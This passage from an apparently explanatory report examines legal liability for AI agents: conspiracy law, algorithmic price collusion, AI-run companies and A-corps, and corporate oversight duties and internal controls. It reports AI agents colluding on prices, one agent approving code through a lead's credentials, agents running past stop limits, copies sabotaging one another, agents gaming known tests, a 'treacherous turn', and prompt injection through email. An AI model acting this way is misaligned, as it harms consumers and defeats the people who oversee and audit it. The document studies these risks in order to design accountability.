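A crime that no human planned is a harder case. In another of the paper's examples, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme, hiring people to register a company and organise meetings. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee this one, and the people hired may not have understood what they were helping to set up. More layers of agents make the user's knowledge harder to prove. The paper compares such groups to terrorist cells, in which each branch knows little about the others.

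The paper assesses the liability of four parties in each of five scenarios, giving 20 outcomes. The party is clearly liable in only one, may be liable in ten, depending on what it knew, intended or neglected, and is not liable in the other nine. These figures overstate the gap in liability, because five of the nine concern the AI agent itself, which cannot be liable in any scenario, and another party may be liable in the same scenario.

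Conspiracy law can hold people liable for a crime they did not carry out themselves, but it requires an agreement between people. Two users who agree to run a fraud through their AI agents are conspirators, even if they have had very little contact. Software cannot be a party to a criminal agreement, so a user who runs the same fraud alone with a hundred AI agents is not a conspirator.

*Pinkerton v. United States* (1946) extends a conspirator's liability to crimes that partners commit to further the plan, if those crimes were reasonably foreseeable. The brothers Walter and Daniel Pinkerton had conspired to evade taxes on whiskey. The Supreme Court upheld Daniel's conviction for offences that only Walter had carried out, although Daniel was in prison for part of the time. Some US states reject the *Pinkerton* rule.

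Suppose two fraudsters agree to sell fake fire-safety certificates, and each runs a team of AI agents. If one orders an agent to break into the public register and add false entries, the other may also be guilty of the break-in under *Pinkerton*, which can extend one person's guilt to another. But if the agent breaks in without being told to, its owner may lack the intent that the hacking offence requires. If so, the owner has not committed the offence, and software cannot commit one, so there is no guilt for *Pinkerton* to extend to the other fraudster.

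On English law, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* relies on older cases in which people were guilty of further crimes they had foreseen as possible. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that test in *R v Jogee* (2016). Foresight is now only evidence that someone intended to help or encourage the crime, so a user who merely realised that an agent might go further would be harder to convict than the paper suggests.

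The paper's proposals for closing the gap include making users and taskers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and creating an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards. Strict liability would remove the need to prove what anyone knew. But a courier who delivered one parcel for an AI agent could then be convicted, which is hard to justify when the company that built the agent had far more control.

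### Pricing agents that learn to keep prices high

Agents with different owners can also harm the public without planning to. Suppose the hotel group and a rival each let an AI agent set room prices. If both agents learn that undercutting the other starts a price war, prices may stay high even though the agents never exchange a message. Economists call this tacit collusion.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues demonstrated it in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They used Q-learning, an older technique in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of how well each one pays over time. Two such programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. They could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate. The researchers measured the outcome as

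Δ = (π − πₙ) ÷ (πₘ − πₙ)

where π is the average profit the programs earned, πₙ is the profit under ordinary competition and πₘ is the profit if the firms acted as a single monopoly. A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means full monopoly. If each hotel would earn $100,000 under competition and $150,000 under monopoly, a value of 0.85 means that each earns $142,500.

In the main experiment the value was about 0.85. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. This suggests that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, rather than failed to learn how to compete. But they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds in a market that never changed, so it is doubtful that the result applies to real businesses.

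Language models need far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer placed agents built on GPT-4 in a similar market for 300 rounds. The instructions asked for high long-run profit and did not mention collusion, yet prices settled above the competitive level. Agents reminded that lower prices usually sell more units charged less than agents without the reminder, but still more than the competitive level. The agents' written plans showed concern about price wars, which the researchers identified as one cause of the high prices.

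Later experiments have let agents communicate with each other. Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had language models act as sellers in simulated auctions and found that the models colluded more when they could message each other, with large differences between models. In a vending machine simulation that Andon Labs ran in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its competitors and got them to agree.

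Some evidence also comes from real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, inferring from sudden changes in pricing patterns which ones had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had apparently adopted it. The researchers could not observe the software itself, so the study does not show how the programs kept prices up.

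### Why competition law needs an agreement

The obstacle in competition cases is that two AI pricing agents may never agree on anything. Attributing an employee's conduct to the company is seldom difficult. In the UK, a company answers for anti-competitive conduct by its employees, and sometimes its agents, without any need to find a directing mind. The regulator can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

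Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits a "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that restrains trade. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit cannot proceed if it alleges only parallel conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy. EU law also covers "concerted practices", which fall short of a full agreement, but companies may still adapt independently to what their competitors do.

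Using software does not protect people who agree to fix prices. In 2015 David Topkins pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing the prices of posters sold on Amazon. The sellers had agreed on prices and used software to keep to them. Cases are harder when competitors buy the same pricing software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), guests accused Las Vegas hotels of raising room prices by doing this. The Ninth Circuit held that the hotels' separate licences with the software company did not restrain trade.

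The legal scholar Donald Turner gave the classic defence of this limit in 1962. By his reasoning, a hotel that can see its rival's prices has to take them into account, and a court could hardly order it to ignore them. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers who keep prices high by relying on each other's restraint have in effect accepted an offer, so the law could treat their conduct as an agreement. US courts have mostly followed Turner.

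Turner's argument is weaker for AI agents, because a court can order a company to change its software more easily than it can tell a manager how to think. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning pricing programs that reward a rival for keeping its price high and punish it for cutting it. Investigators could test a program by feeding it invented prices and observing its response, and they would not have to prove an agreement.

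California has taken a more modest step. Since January 2026, people who sue under its competition law no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. The same statute bans using shared pricing algorithms as part of an agreement to restrain trade, so the ban would probably not cover two hotels whose separate agents had merely learned to match each other's prices.

The case would be stronger if the agents had exchanged messages. If the hotel group's agent wrote "let's both charge $200" and the rival's agent accepted, the logs would contain something very like an agreement, even if neither owner knew about it. US contract law lets electronic agents bind their owners to a deal that no human has reviewed. A court could apply the same reasoning in a civil competition case, although a criminal conviction would need a person with the required intent.

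Mukherjee and Chang also apply their operational agency framework to algorithmic price-fixing. Under their approach, an instruction to avoid price wars would be evidence of what the hotel group wanted, but it would not show that the rival had agreed to anything. Harrington's test avoids that problem, but it suits a program with a fixed pricing rule better than a language model. Fish and colleagues changed their agents' prices by altering a few phrases in their instructions, so an agent that passed the test under one set of instructions might fail it after the hotel group rewrote them.

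## Companies run by AI agents

When a regulator fines a company for fixing prices, the company counts as one wrongdoer and pays from its own funds. Several legal scholars have asked whether a company could be liable in the same way for the actions of a group of AI agents, if the agents made the decisions that managers and staff make now.

### What the company form does

*The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 2000) describes a firm as the common party to contracts with its employees, suppliers and customers. To fill this role, a firm needs someone with clear authority to sign for it and a pool of assets that the other side can claim if it breaks a contract. A person who runs a business alone has both, as does a company, but the company's assets are separate from those of its owners and managers.

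The separation protects both pools. Suppose four people each put $50,000 into a company that sells heaters, and the company owes a supplier $150,000. One of the four then goes bankrupt, owing a bank $500,000. The supplier has first claim on the company's $200,000. The bank can take over the bankrupt owner's shares, worth a quarter of the remaining $50,000, but it cannot close the company to get at the money. Suppose instead that a heater starts a fire and the company owes a shopkeeper $1,000,000. Under limited liability, the shopkeeper and the supplier can claim the company's $200,000, but not the owners' houses.

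Hansmann and Kraakman regard limited liability as less important than shielding a firm's assets from its owners' creditors. People could not practicably arrange that shielding by contract, because each owner would need the consent of all their personal creditors. Ricks (2016), in *Organizational Law As Commitment Device*, calls this the dominant view among business law scholars but questions it. The theory is mainly about creditors who chose to deal with the company, such as a supplier, who can demand payment in advance if the company has little money. A neighbouring shopkeeper with a claim against the company may never have agreed to deal with it, and so had no chance to set terms.

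A company also keeps its name, debts and contracts after every owner, manager and employee has left, and a court can hold it liable even if nobody knows which employee did the damage. Both features would be useful for a group of AI agents, in which a subagent may exist for a few minutes and leave only a log entry.

### Groups that never registered

Some online groups have tried to do business without forming a company. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) runs a project through programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. People who hold its tokens can usually vote on changes. US courts have had to decide whom a victim can sue when such a group has never registered as a legal entity.

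In one case, customers sued for negligence after losing their deposits in a phishing attack on a developer who worked on the bZx protocol. According to Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack*, they argued that each defendant was a partner in the bZx DAO and therefore liable for the whole loss. In March 2023 a federal court in California let the partnership claim go ahead.

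Another California case concerned Lido, a DAO that runs a cryptocurrency service. Andrew Samuels lost money on its tokens and argued that Lido should have registered them as securities. Lido replied that it was only software and that nobody could sue it. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case continue. According to The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions*, the judge applied the rule that people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, whether or not they mean to.

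The court kept three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, in the case because Samuels had plausibly alleged that they took part in running Lido. It dismissed the claim against a fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because the complaint did not allege that the firm had taken part, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. Miles Jennings, a lawyer at Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, said that even posting in a forum might now make someone liable, according to ForkLog. Jennings was an interested party, and the ruling was an early one. It set no precedent, DL News reports, and the judge accepted that later evidence might show that the firms were not partners.

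In a case against Ooki, the successor to the bZx DAO, the court treated the group as an "unincorporated association" rather than a partnership. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* notes that this was a default judgment, which a court can give when a defendant does not answer the claim. The three cases show that courts will let a victim sue an unregistered group and that active members risk having to pay with their own money, but none of the rulings finally decided that a contested group was a partnership.

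A partnership needs at least two legal persons, so someone who runs a hundred AI agents alone has no partners and owes the debts personally. People who pool their agents face a greater risk. If the owners of the 100 certification agents in the earlier example shared the profits and ran the pool together, each might owe the shopkeeper the whole $1,000,000. The four companies in the purchasing case are probably safe from this claim, because they trade with one another and do not own a business together.

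### Putting software in control of an LLC

The DAO cases concern groups that neglected to register. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that anyone who does register can already give software most of the practical powers of a legal person. Bayern uses the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible American form whose owners ("members") can arrange its management almost as they like in an operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

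1. A founder creates an LLC and is its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it will do whatever a certain program decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment and intellectual property the program needs.
4. The founder leaves, so that the LLC has no members at all.

The program can then hold property, make contracts and go to court through the LLC. It does not have to be intelligent; it could be an online escrow service. Regulators and victims can still act against the LLC, which will lose every lawsuit by default unless the program has some way to hire a lawyer.

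Matthew Scherer objects that courts would not let an LLC carry on after its only member had left, because the legislatures that wrote LLC statutes never intended this. Bayern proposes two ways around this objection. The founder can create two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and then leave both. Or the LLC can keep human members but require so many of them to agree to any change that they will never reach agreement. In a post for an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) asks whether an LLC with no members differs from one with thousands who can act only unanimously. States generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state that created it, so the arrangement would need only one permissive state.

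The second workaround is hard to rebut, because LLCs with deadlocked human members already exist and courts recognise them. But Bayern is describing what current statutes allow, and concedes that legislatures could repeal them. For the shopkeeper, an LLC without members would be close to the worst defendant to sue. It has a name and perhaps a bank account, but once the account is empty, there is no owner to pursue.

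### LoPucki's warning about crime

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts Bayern's reading of the law but finds the result alarming. LoPucki expects companies without human controllers to do best in crime, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by humans. Software can't be arrested or deterred by the threat of prison, and it can copy itself before anyone shuts it down. One of LoPucki's examples is a program that matches hired killers with customers and launders its fee through layers of shell companies.

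In this account a company gives the software an identity behind which to hide. A bank or landlord that deals with an LLC has no reason to suspect that no human is involved. LoPucki lists four weaknesses in company law that make this possible:

- Software can lawfully have sole control of American LLCs and of most kinds of company in most countries.
- A company can quickly move to a different legal system.
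- Governments, especially in the United States, often do not know who controls the companies they register.
- States compete for registration fees, so a state that tightened its rules would mostly lose business to the others.

The third weakness remains. By March 2025 the US Treasury had exempted companies created in the United States from reporting their real owners to the federal government.

LoPucki's forecast that crime would come first is less well supported. It rests on what software could do, not on any record of companies run by AI agents, and many of the businesses proposed for them were harmless, such as bike rental and data storage. A human criminal can also use AI agents and an anonymous LLC without giving up control of either. Most of LoPucki's evidence therefore applies to anonymous companies of every kind, and a registry of owners would address much of the problem.

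### Which human, and which agent?

The A-corp is meant to keep the company form but remove the anonymity. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) introduces it with a story set in 2030. A homeowner lets an AI agent fix a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and brings in a cluster of small, cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent recorded in the log as having approved the connection.

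Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" from "thick" identity. Thin identity links what an AI agent did to the human behind it. Banks do something similar when they check who their customers are. Thick identity is harder to define. It divides the models, copies and subagents into units that each have lasting, consistent goals, so that the law can penalize the unit that made the decision.

The example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, shows why the division matters. Whenever Betty misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins care only that one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to whatever Betty did, and the law has to punish both. Copies of an AI agent could be in either position, and counting them doesn't show which.

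Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity alone is not enough, because humans cannot always prevent the harm. They compare an AI agent's owner to Wal-Mart when one of its employees commits a murder. Wal-Mart might have been careless in hiring, but often it could not have known, and the law would be very odd if it could punish Wal-Mart but not the murderer. The comparison understates how much power companies have over software. A developer can quickly retrain an agent and test thousands of copies before release, which Wal-Mart cannot do with an employee, so the comparison fits users better than developers.

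### How an A-corp would work

One or more humans would create an A-corp by registering as its owners. The registry would be public, and a sale of the A-corp would take effect only once recorded there. The A-corp would get a unique number, like a passport number, and could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

The owner would then give an AI manager the master key, a secret digital key that lets its holder do anything the A-corp can lawfully do, including spending its money and settling its lawsuits. The manager could issue other agents tokens with narrower powers, much like the signed credentials described earlier. In the story, one copy could look at the network settings but not change them, and another could approve purchases of up to $100. The registry could publish such limits, so a bank could check them in well under a second and refuse anything outside them.

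Arbel and colleagues would treat whatever an AI agent does under an A-corp's identity as the A-corp's own act. The law would not recognize a subagent as a separate party, so the A-corp could not defend itself by saying that a subagent had exceeded its powers. An employer, by contrast, can sometimes escape liability because an employee was on a "frolic", acting for their own purposes rather than the employer's.

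This works well for contracts and payments, where the other side can insist on a credential. It works less well for the crime in Arbel and colleagues' story, where an agent breaks into a contractor's network without showing anyone its credential. They also write that without the certificate, the A-corp has legally done nothing. A victim would need other evidence that the agent belonged to the A-corp, and a court would need a rule attributing unsigned acts to the A-corp.

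Too few people would probably register voluntarily. Pedestrians cannot check an AI-driven car's credentials before it hits them, and both parties to an illegal sale prefer to stay anonymous. The A-corp proposal would therefore eventually require AI agents that take significant public actions to act through an A-corp, and require businesses to check that they do. A milder version would cover only fields such as finance, health care and driving. Delaware requires ordinary corporations to have human directors, but Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise DAOs governed by software, so allowing A-corps would be a smaller legal change than it sounds.

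The table compares the A-corp with the alternatives.

| | Ordinary company | Bayern's LLC without members | A-corp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | People or other companies, sometimes anonymous | None | Humans named on a public registry |
| Who decides | Directors and managers | A program, under the operating agreement | AI agents that hold the master key or a token |
| How outsiders check authority | Job titles, documents, phone calls | The operating agreement, if they can see it | A digital signature, checked against the registry |
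| What a victim can collect | The company's assets, and in exceptional cases the owners' | The LLC's assets | The A-corp's assets, and in exceptional cases the owners' |

Suppose the vendor in the purchasing case had put its orchestrator and checking subagent into an A-corp with $50,000. The shopkeeper would know whom to sue and would not have to show which of the two agents made the mistake. But if the court assigned the A-corp the vendor's 30% share, or $300,000, the shopkeeper would collect at most $50,000 of it. To get the rest, the shopkeeper would have to prove that the vendor itself was careless, for example by designing a product that never consulted the public register. If the court instead treated the vendor as the agents' employer, the vendor would owe the whole share even without that proof.

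### Why ownership is supposed to make the agents behave

Arbel and colleagues do not propose that anyone sort AI agents by their goals. They expect the agents to sort themselves once property is at stake. The argument has six premises:

1. Capable AI agents pursue goals, and change course when one route becomes too costly.
2. Whatever its goal, an agent needs resources, above all the computing power it runs on.
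3. AI agents will hold those resources through A-corps.
4. When an A-corp does harm, a court takes some of its resources, which sets back the goals of the agents that run it.
5. The agents in charge will therefore give broad powers only to agents that share their goals, and narrow, supervised powers to the rest.
6. An A-corp that misjudges this will run out of money and computing power, so the survivors will be those that act consistently.

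If all six hold, an A-corp will take care to avoid liability even if none of its agents was trained to care about the law, and anyone who sues it will be suing the entity that made the decision.

### Testing the premises

Arbel and colleagues claim that AI agents respond to costs. The usual objection is that this attributes human feelings to software, since penalties work on people through fear. They answer that their claim is only about behaviour, and point out that even bacteria swim away from toxins. This is a fair reply, and they have put a simulation online in which language models change their decisions as the legal penalties change. But in such a test the model is told the penalty when it decides. A real judgment may come three years after the harm, long after a subagent that exists for an hour to check some paperwork has finished its task. The claim is therefore plausible for a managing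 agent with a lasting goal, but doubtful for most of the agents under it.

It also covers only harm that an agent could avoid by choosing differently. An A-corp with a lot to lose might check its work more carefully, but a penalty could not deter a mistake that none of its agents knew about, such as the invented certificate.

AI agents need computing power, but whether they must get it through an A-corp depends almost entirely on the legal mandate. Without a mandate, people could run unregistered agents, a problem that signed credentials share. Bayern's (2014) *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* starts from the observation that Bitcoin lets software do business without a bank. Arbel and colleagues reply that sellers of computing power would rather deal with a registered customer they can sue, and that access to American markets gives the United States leverage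 over foreign registries. These pressures should keep large operations inside the system, though small ones could stay outside it.

Another difficulty is that the human owner can take the A-corp's money out as dividends and wind it up, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. An agent that expects this has little reason to guard the money for its own purposes. They suggest that a sensible owner might let good AI managers spend part of the funds on their own goals, as a kind of salary. However, few hotel groups are likely to want a purchasing agent to spend money on its own goals.

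The threat of losing money also works only up to the amount an A-corp has. In the earlier example, a $1 register check was worth making because it removed a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1,000,000 fire. But an A-corp with $5,000 can lose no more than that, so the check saves it only 50 cents on average. A manager that weighs costs as carefully as the theory assumes would skip the check.

To share power wisely, the manager also has to know which agents have the same goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The two might cooperate or fight over the budget, and neither can be sure in advance. The manager can grant limited permissions at first and extend them as it learns more, as a founder does with new staff. In an Anthropic experiment, three copies of one model sabotaged one another, which suggests that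 this caution is necessary. But the simulated consultancies of Shen and colleagues showed that a shared goal does not guarantee consistent conduct.

The argument from survival has a different weakness. Bankruptcy removes companies that lose money, but many harmful companies are profitable. An A-corp that cheats customers who never notice will outlast an honest competitor. Competition may well produce A-corps with consistent goals, which makes it easier to design penalties that influence them. But those goals can still be unlawful, and a consistent wrongdoer may be better than a confused one at hiding evidence. Arbel and colleagues base this argument on human companies, which respond to liability when victims are likely to find out and sue.

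### Thinly funded companies and veil piercing

An owner who understood these incentives might set up a thousand A-corps with $5,000 each instead of one with $5,000,000. Arbel and colleagues think registration fees and the nuisance of running so many companies would discourage this, and point out that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries. But AT&T's human managers would have to run those subsidiaries, and AI managers could run a thousand small companies with much less trouble.

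Courts can sometimes ignore limited liability and make a company's owners pay, which lawyers call "piercing the corporate veil". According to Arbel and colleagues, a court may do this if the owners underfunded the company, mixed its money with their own, or used it to cover up a fraud. They want courts to do this readily with A-corps. Past cases on underfunding are not very encouraging. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which they cite, a New York taxi owner had divided a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. A pedestrian injured by one of the cabs tried to make the owner pay personally, but New York's highest court held that underfunding was not a sufficient reason.

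Their proposal limits owners' liability by default, partly to persuade people to register before the law requires it, but they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. Even with unlimited liability, though, creditors can recover only what the owner has. A person with no savings could agree, for a fee, to be listed on the registry as the owner of a hundred A-corps. The registry would then list a real human, as thin identity requires, but the shopkeeper would still go unpaid. Requiring each A-corp to hold a minimum amount of capital, set higher for riskier work, would address both problems more directly than veil piercing.

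### Deception and concentrated power

AI safety researchers worry about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to act freely. A company would give such a system a lawful way to collect money in the meantime. Arbel and colleagues reply that the system would seek resources anyway, and that it is better if a court can see and seize them. A system that can make money lawfully has less to gain from breaking the rules, and other A-corps that profit from an orderly market would have a reason to help stop one that threatened it.

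The reply is stronger for a system whose goal is a steady income than for one waiting to take a single decisive act, because a court seizes assets only after the act. Help from other A-corps is also uncertain, because they might share the fault if most of them ran on the same model. Arbel and colleagues themselves mention that governments might have to require variety in how developers train models.

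A slower danger is that A-corps succeed and come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that the profits from automation will go to someone, and as things stand that may be a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and distribute the money among the people A-corps displace. Humans would keep the vote, and could limit an A-corp's size until it had a good safety record. These measures depend on humans keeping control of politics. LoPucki notes that American companies have a constitutional right to spend money on election campaigns, and that software in control of a company could use that right. A legislature that created A-corps would have to decide whether they should have it, though they would not need it to buy goods or be sued.

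### The case against legal personhood for AI

In an A-corp, the company is the legal person and the software inside it remains property, so the Idaho and Utah statutes against AI personhood might not forbid A-corps. Many of the published objections to AI personhood still apply to them.

The most common objection to making AI systems legal persons is that developers and operators would use an AI "person" to avoid accountability. Clifford Chance's *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?*, which the law firm wrote with SoftBank's chief legal officer, reports this concern among critics. They add that a human owner or an insurer would end up paying anyway, and they fear that AI systems would go on to claim rights meant for conscious beings. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic persons" for some robots, but the idea met with so much criticism that it went no further.

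Arbel and colleagues have a partial answer. Their registry names a human owner, and a person who carelessly builds or uses a dangerous agent stays liable for that carelessness. The owner would escape only liability without fault, and only for damages beyond the money in the A-corp. That protection matters more when victims can't prove fault, which is often the case with groups of AI agents. The legal scholars Jack Balkin and Ryan Calo would instead ask how to divide rights and duties among the humans involved, without creating a new defendant.

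Abbott and Sarch (2019) reach a similar conclusion about criminal law. They reject punishing AI systems because of the drawbacks and the radical legal changes it would require, though they accept that punishment might deter others and express society's disapproval, and that it need not be unjust. They prefer modest changes to the offences that apply to people, and wider civil liability. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, is more pessimistic about all such proposals, and argues that AI's capacity for harm is outgrowing the ability of even strict legal and political institutions to restrain it.

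Clifford Chance would require companies that use high-risk AI to buy insurance or pay into a fund for victims, without changing the law on personhood. If the company had followed approved procedures, the insurer or fund would pay without proof of fault, somewhat as New Zealand compensates people for accidents. The firm admits that this would take years of international coordination and that it fits poorly with American habits of litigation.

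A legislature could combine the two ideas by requiring every A-corp to carry insurance. The shopkeeper would then be paid even if the A-corp had only $5,000. But unless the insurer charged more to A-corps that skip the register check, insurance would weaken an A-corp's reason to take care, as it does for any company, and remove most of the threat Arbel and colleagues rely on.

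## Oversight duties and internal checks from corporate governance

Supporters of the A-corp expect it to police itself because its AI managers would have money to lose. For ordinary companies, courts and legislatures rely on other measures as well as that motive. They expect directors to set up ways to learn about problems, and they often treat a company more leniently if it reports its own wrongdoing. Accountants add internal checks on the staff who spend the company's money. These measures were designed for human workers, and some work much less well on software.

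### What directors must do to find out about trouble

Delaware law governs the internal affairs of most large US companies. Its duty of oversight comes from *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and shareholders blamed the directors for not noticing. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention.

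*Stone v. Ritter* (2006) settled the test for oversight liability. Directors are liable if they "utterly" failed to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set one up and then "consciously" failed to monitor it. A board that had a reasonable system and still missed wrongdoing is not liable.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report bad test results to it. Delaware's supreme court let the case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only food. Managers' routine dealings with food inspectors were not enough, because they did not bring the problem to the board.

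A 2023 decision about McDonald's extended the duty of oversight to officers, the senior managers who run a company day to day. Officers must oversee their own areas and report serious warnings upwards. The case concerned sexual harassment. The court later dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the warnings.

Directors may not ignore a "red flag", a sign of trouble "visible to the careful observer" (an earlier Delaware case, quoted in Petrin, 2026, *AI Accountability from the Outside In*). But the *Caremark* judge called a claim for failed oversight "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Delaware treats failed oversight as disloyalty, so shareholders must show that directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. Judges dismiss most of these claims before hearing evidence, and those that survive tend to settle. The Blue Bell case settled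 for $60 million, and one against Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million.

The money goes to the company, because shareholders bring these claims on its behalf. The shopkeeper in the purchasing case could not use *Caremark*. The hotel group's shareholders might use it to make the directors repay what the fire had cost the group.

### A board whose company runs thousands of agents

No Delaware court has yet applied the oversight duty to AI. Petrin expects claims to be easier where AI is central to the business or especially risky. AI is central to the vendor's business, as ice cream was to Blue Bell's. Purchasing is routine for the hotel group, but its guests' fire safety is arguably mission critical.

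By analogy with *Marchand*, directors would need a regular report on what the agents are allowed to do, what has gone wrong and who can shut them down, but nobody expects them to read the logs of thousands of agents. A single ignored alert about a certificate would not be a red flag for the hotel group's board, which never saw it. If a quarterly report showed that staff dismissed 95% of safety alerts and the board moved on to the next agenda item, that would look like a conscious failure. If no such report existed and the board never discussed fire safety, the shareholders' case would resemble *Marchand*.

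Blycha and colleagues believe that staff in most organisations now use AI agents without approval, and often without the directors' knowledge. They argue that directors ought to know about it, and that no responsible director could authorise an agent without a way to limit and revoke its authority. They rely mainly on Australian and English law, under which directors must take reasonable care. In Delaware, showing that directors ought to have known would not be enough to hold them liable.

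Successful lawsuits over a harm make it harder for a company's directors to claim they did not know about it. After a US jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive platforms, the Harvard law professor John Coates asked what the two companies' boards would do with that finding. Petrin argues more generally that, unlike a harm nobody has seen before, a harm that has already led to court judgments is not hard to foresee. Invented documents have already led to such judgments.

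In *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), an Australian federal court accepted that AI can help directors with their papers, but warned them against using summaries instead of reading carefully, and held that the volume of material is no excuse for doing so. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on certain experts, but Petrin notes that this protection does not extend to AI tools. A board that reads only an AI summary of its agents' logs therefore takes the risk that the summary leaves something out.

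Petrin proposes that companies should eventually owe a duty to use AI safely that does not depend on any individual's mistake, and that managers should be judged by the systems they set up. This suits a group of AI agents, where there may be no employee to blame. It could also give directors less personal reason to ask awkward questions, although this effect might be small because so few oversight claims succeed.

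### Internal controls when the staff are software

**Separation of duties** means that the person who requests a payment may not also approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) traces the idea to accounting and cites a warning that it fails if agents can approve one another's requests. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) reports a similar case at a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to approve each code change. Over twelve weeks, 71 of the 263 changes made under that rule had no approval except one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

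The startup could have prevented this by keeping the lead's credentials away from the agent, but that would not make an approver careful. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a team of agents in which the core of the operating system limits each agent to the functions its role requires. The approval agent can still approve a false invoice. An instruction hidden in an email can also travel from the email agent to the invoice agent and on to the coordinator, because each message is permitted.

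**Approval limits** cap how much someone may spend without asking. Tomašev and colleagues propose low caps for agents with a poor record and higher ones as trust grows, though they concede that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy tasks. The cap also has to cover total spending, because an agent limited to $5,000 per order can still spend $49,000 in ten orders of $4,900.

Conventional software should enforce the limit, as it does with signed permissions. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* reports that agents instructed to stop after 30 rounds of work continued to 67 in one case.

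**Independent audit** has a counterpart in the signed reports that Tomašev and colleagues propose for chains of agents. The vendor's agent would check the certification agent's work and send the hotel group a signed report. The hotel group would rely on the vendor's ability to check, so an outside body would have to certify that ability. Financial auditors do something similar when they test a company's controls instead of every payment.

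An auditor can test software more heavily than any employee would tolerate, for example by giving the checking subagent a thousand forged certificates and counting how many it approves. But agents may adapt to tests they know about. *Distributional AGI Safety* predicts that advanced agents will stay just below any fixed threshold, and recommends keeping the exact triggers for intervention secret and changing them.

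**Protected reporting** lets staff raise problems without going through their manager. Since 2002, US law has required listed companies to give employees a confidential way to report accounting problems and has forbidden retaliation. AI agents have no jobs to lose, but in a consultancy simulated by Shen and colleagues, agents that objected were dropped from later emails. Tomašev and colleagues point to aviation, where junior crew may hesitate to correct a much more senior pilot. Models trained to be agreeable may be similarly slow to challenge an orchestrator.

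The equivalent for software would be a direct line from each subagent to a human, which the orchestrator could not read or close. Too many reports would overwhelm the person receiving them, so the arrangement would work only if each person had no more agents than they could properly supervise. An employee put in charge of 5,000 agents has little control and is mainly there to take the blame, a position that Tomašev and colleagues call a "moral crumple zone".

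These four controls mostly prevent or reveal mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also lists controls for recovery, such as inspecting what agents send out of the company. For the hotel group, recovery might mean listing every room that received an uncertified heater.

### Why a company may prefer not to look

A company's monitoring produces evidence that can be used against it. Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman analysed this problem in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). If a company must pay for every offence that comes to light, however hard it tried to prevent it, then its internal investigations reduce the number of offences but make the authorities more likely to discover the rest.

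Suppose a vendor's agents break a safety rule ten times a year. Each breach does $1,000,000 of harm, and the vendor pays a $1,000,000 penalty for each breach the regulator discovers. If the vendor doesn't monitor its agents, the regulator discovers one breach in ten. For $100,000 a year, the vendor could monitor them and prevent four of the ten breaches. The monitoring records would also raise the chance that the regulator discovers each remaining breach to one in two.

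| | Breaches | Expected penalties | Cost of monitoring | Total cost to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 10 | 10 × 10% × $1,000,000 = $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Monitoring, full penalty | 6 | 6 × 50% × $1,000,000 = $3,000,000 | $100,000 | $3,100,000 |
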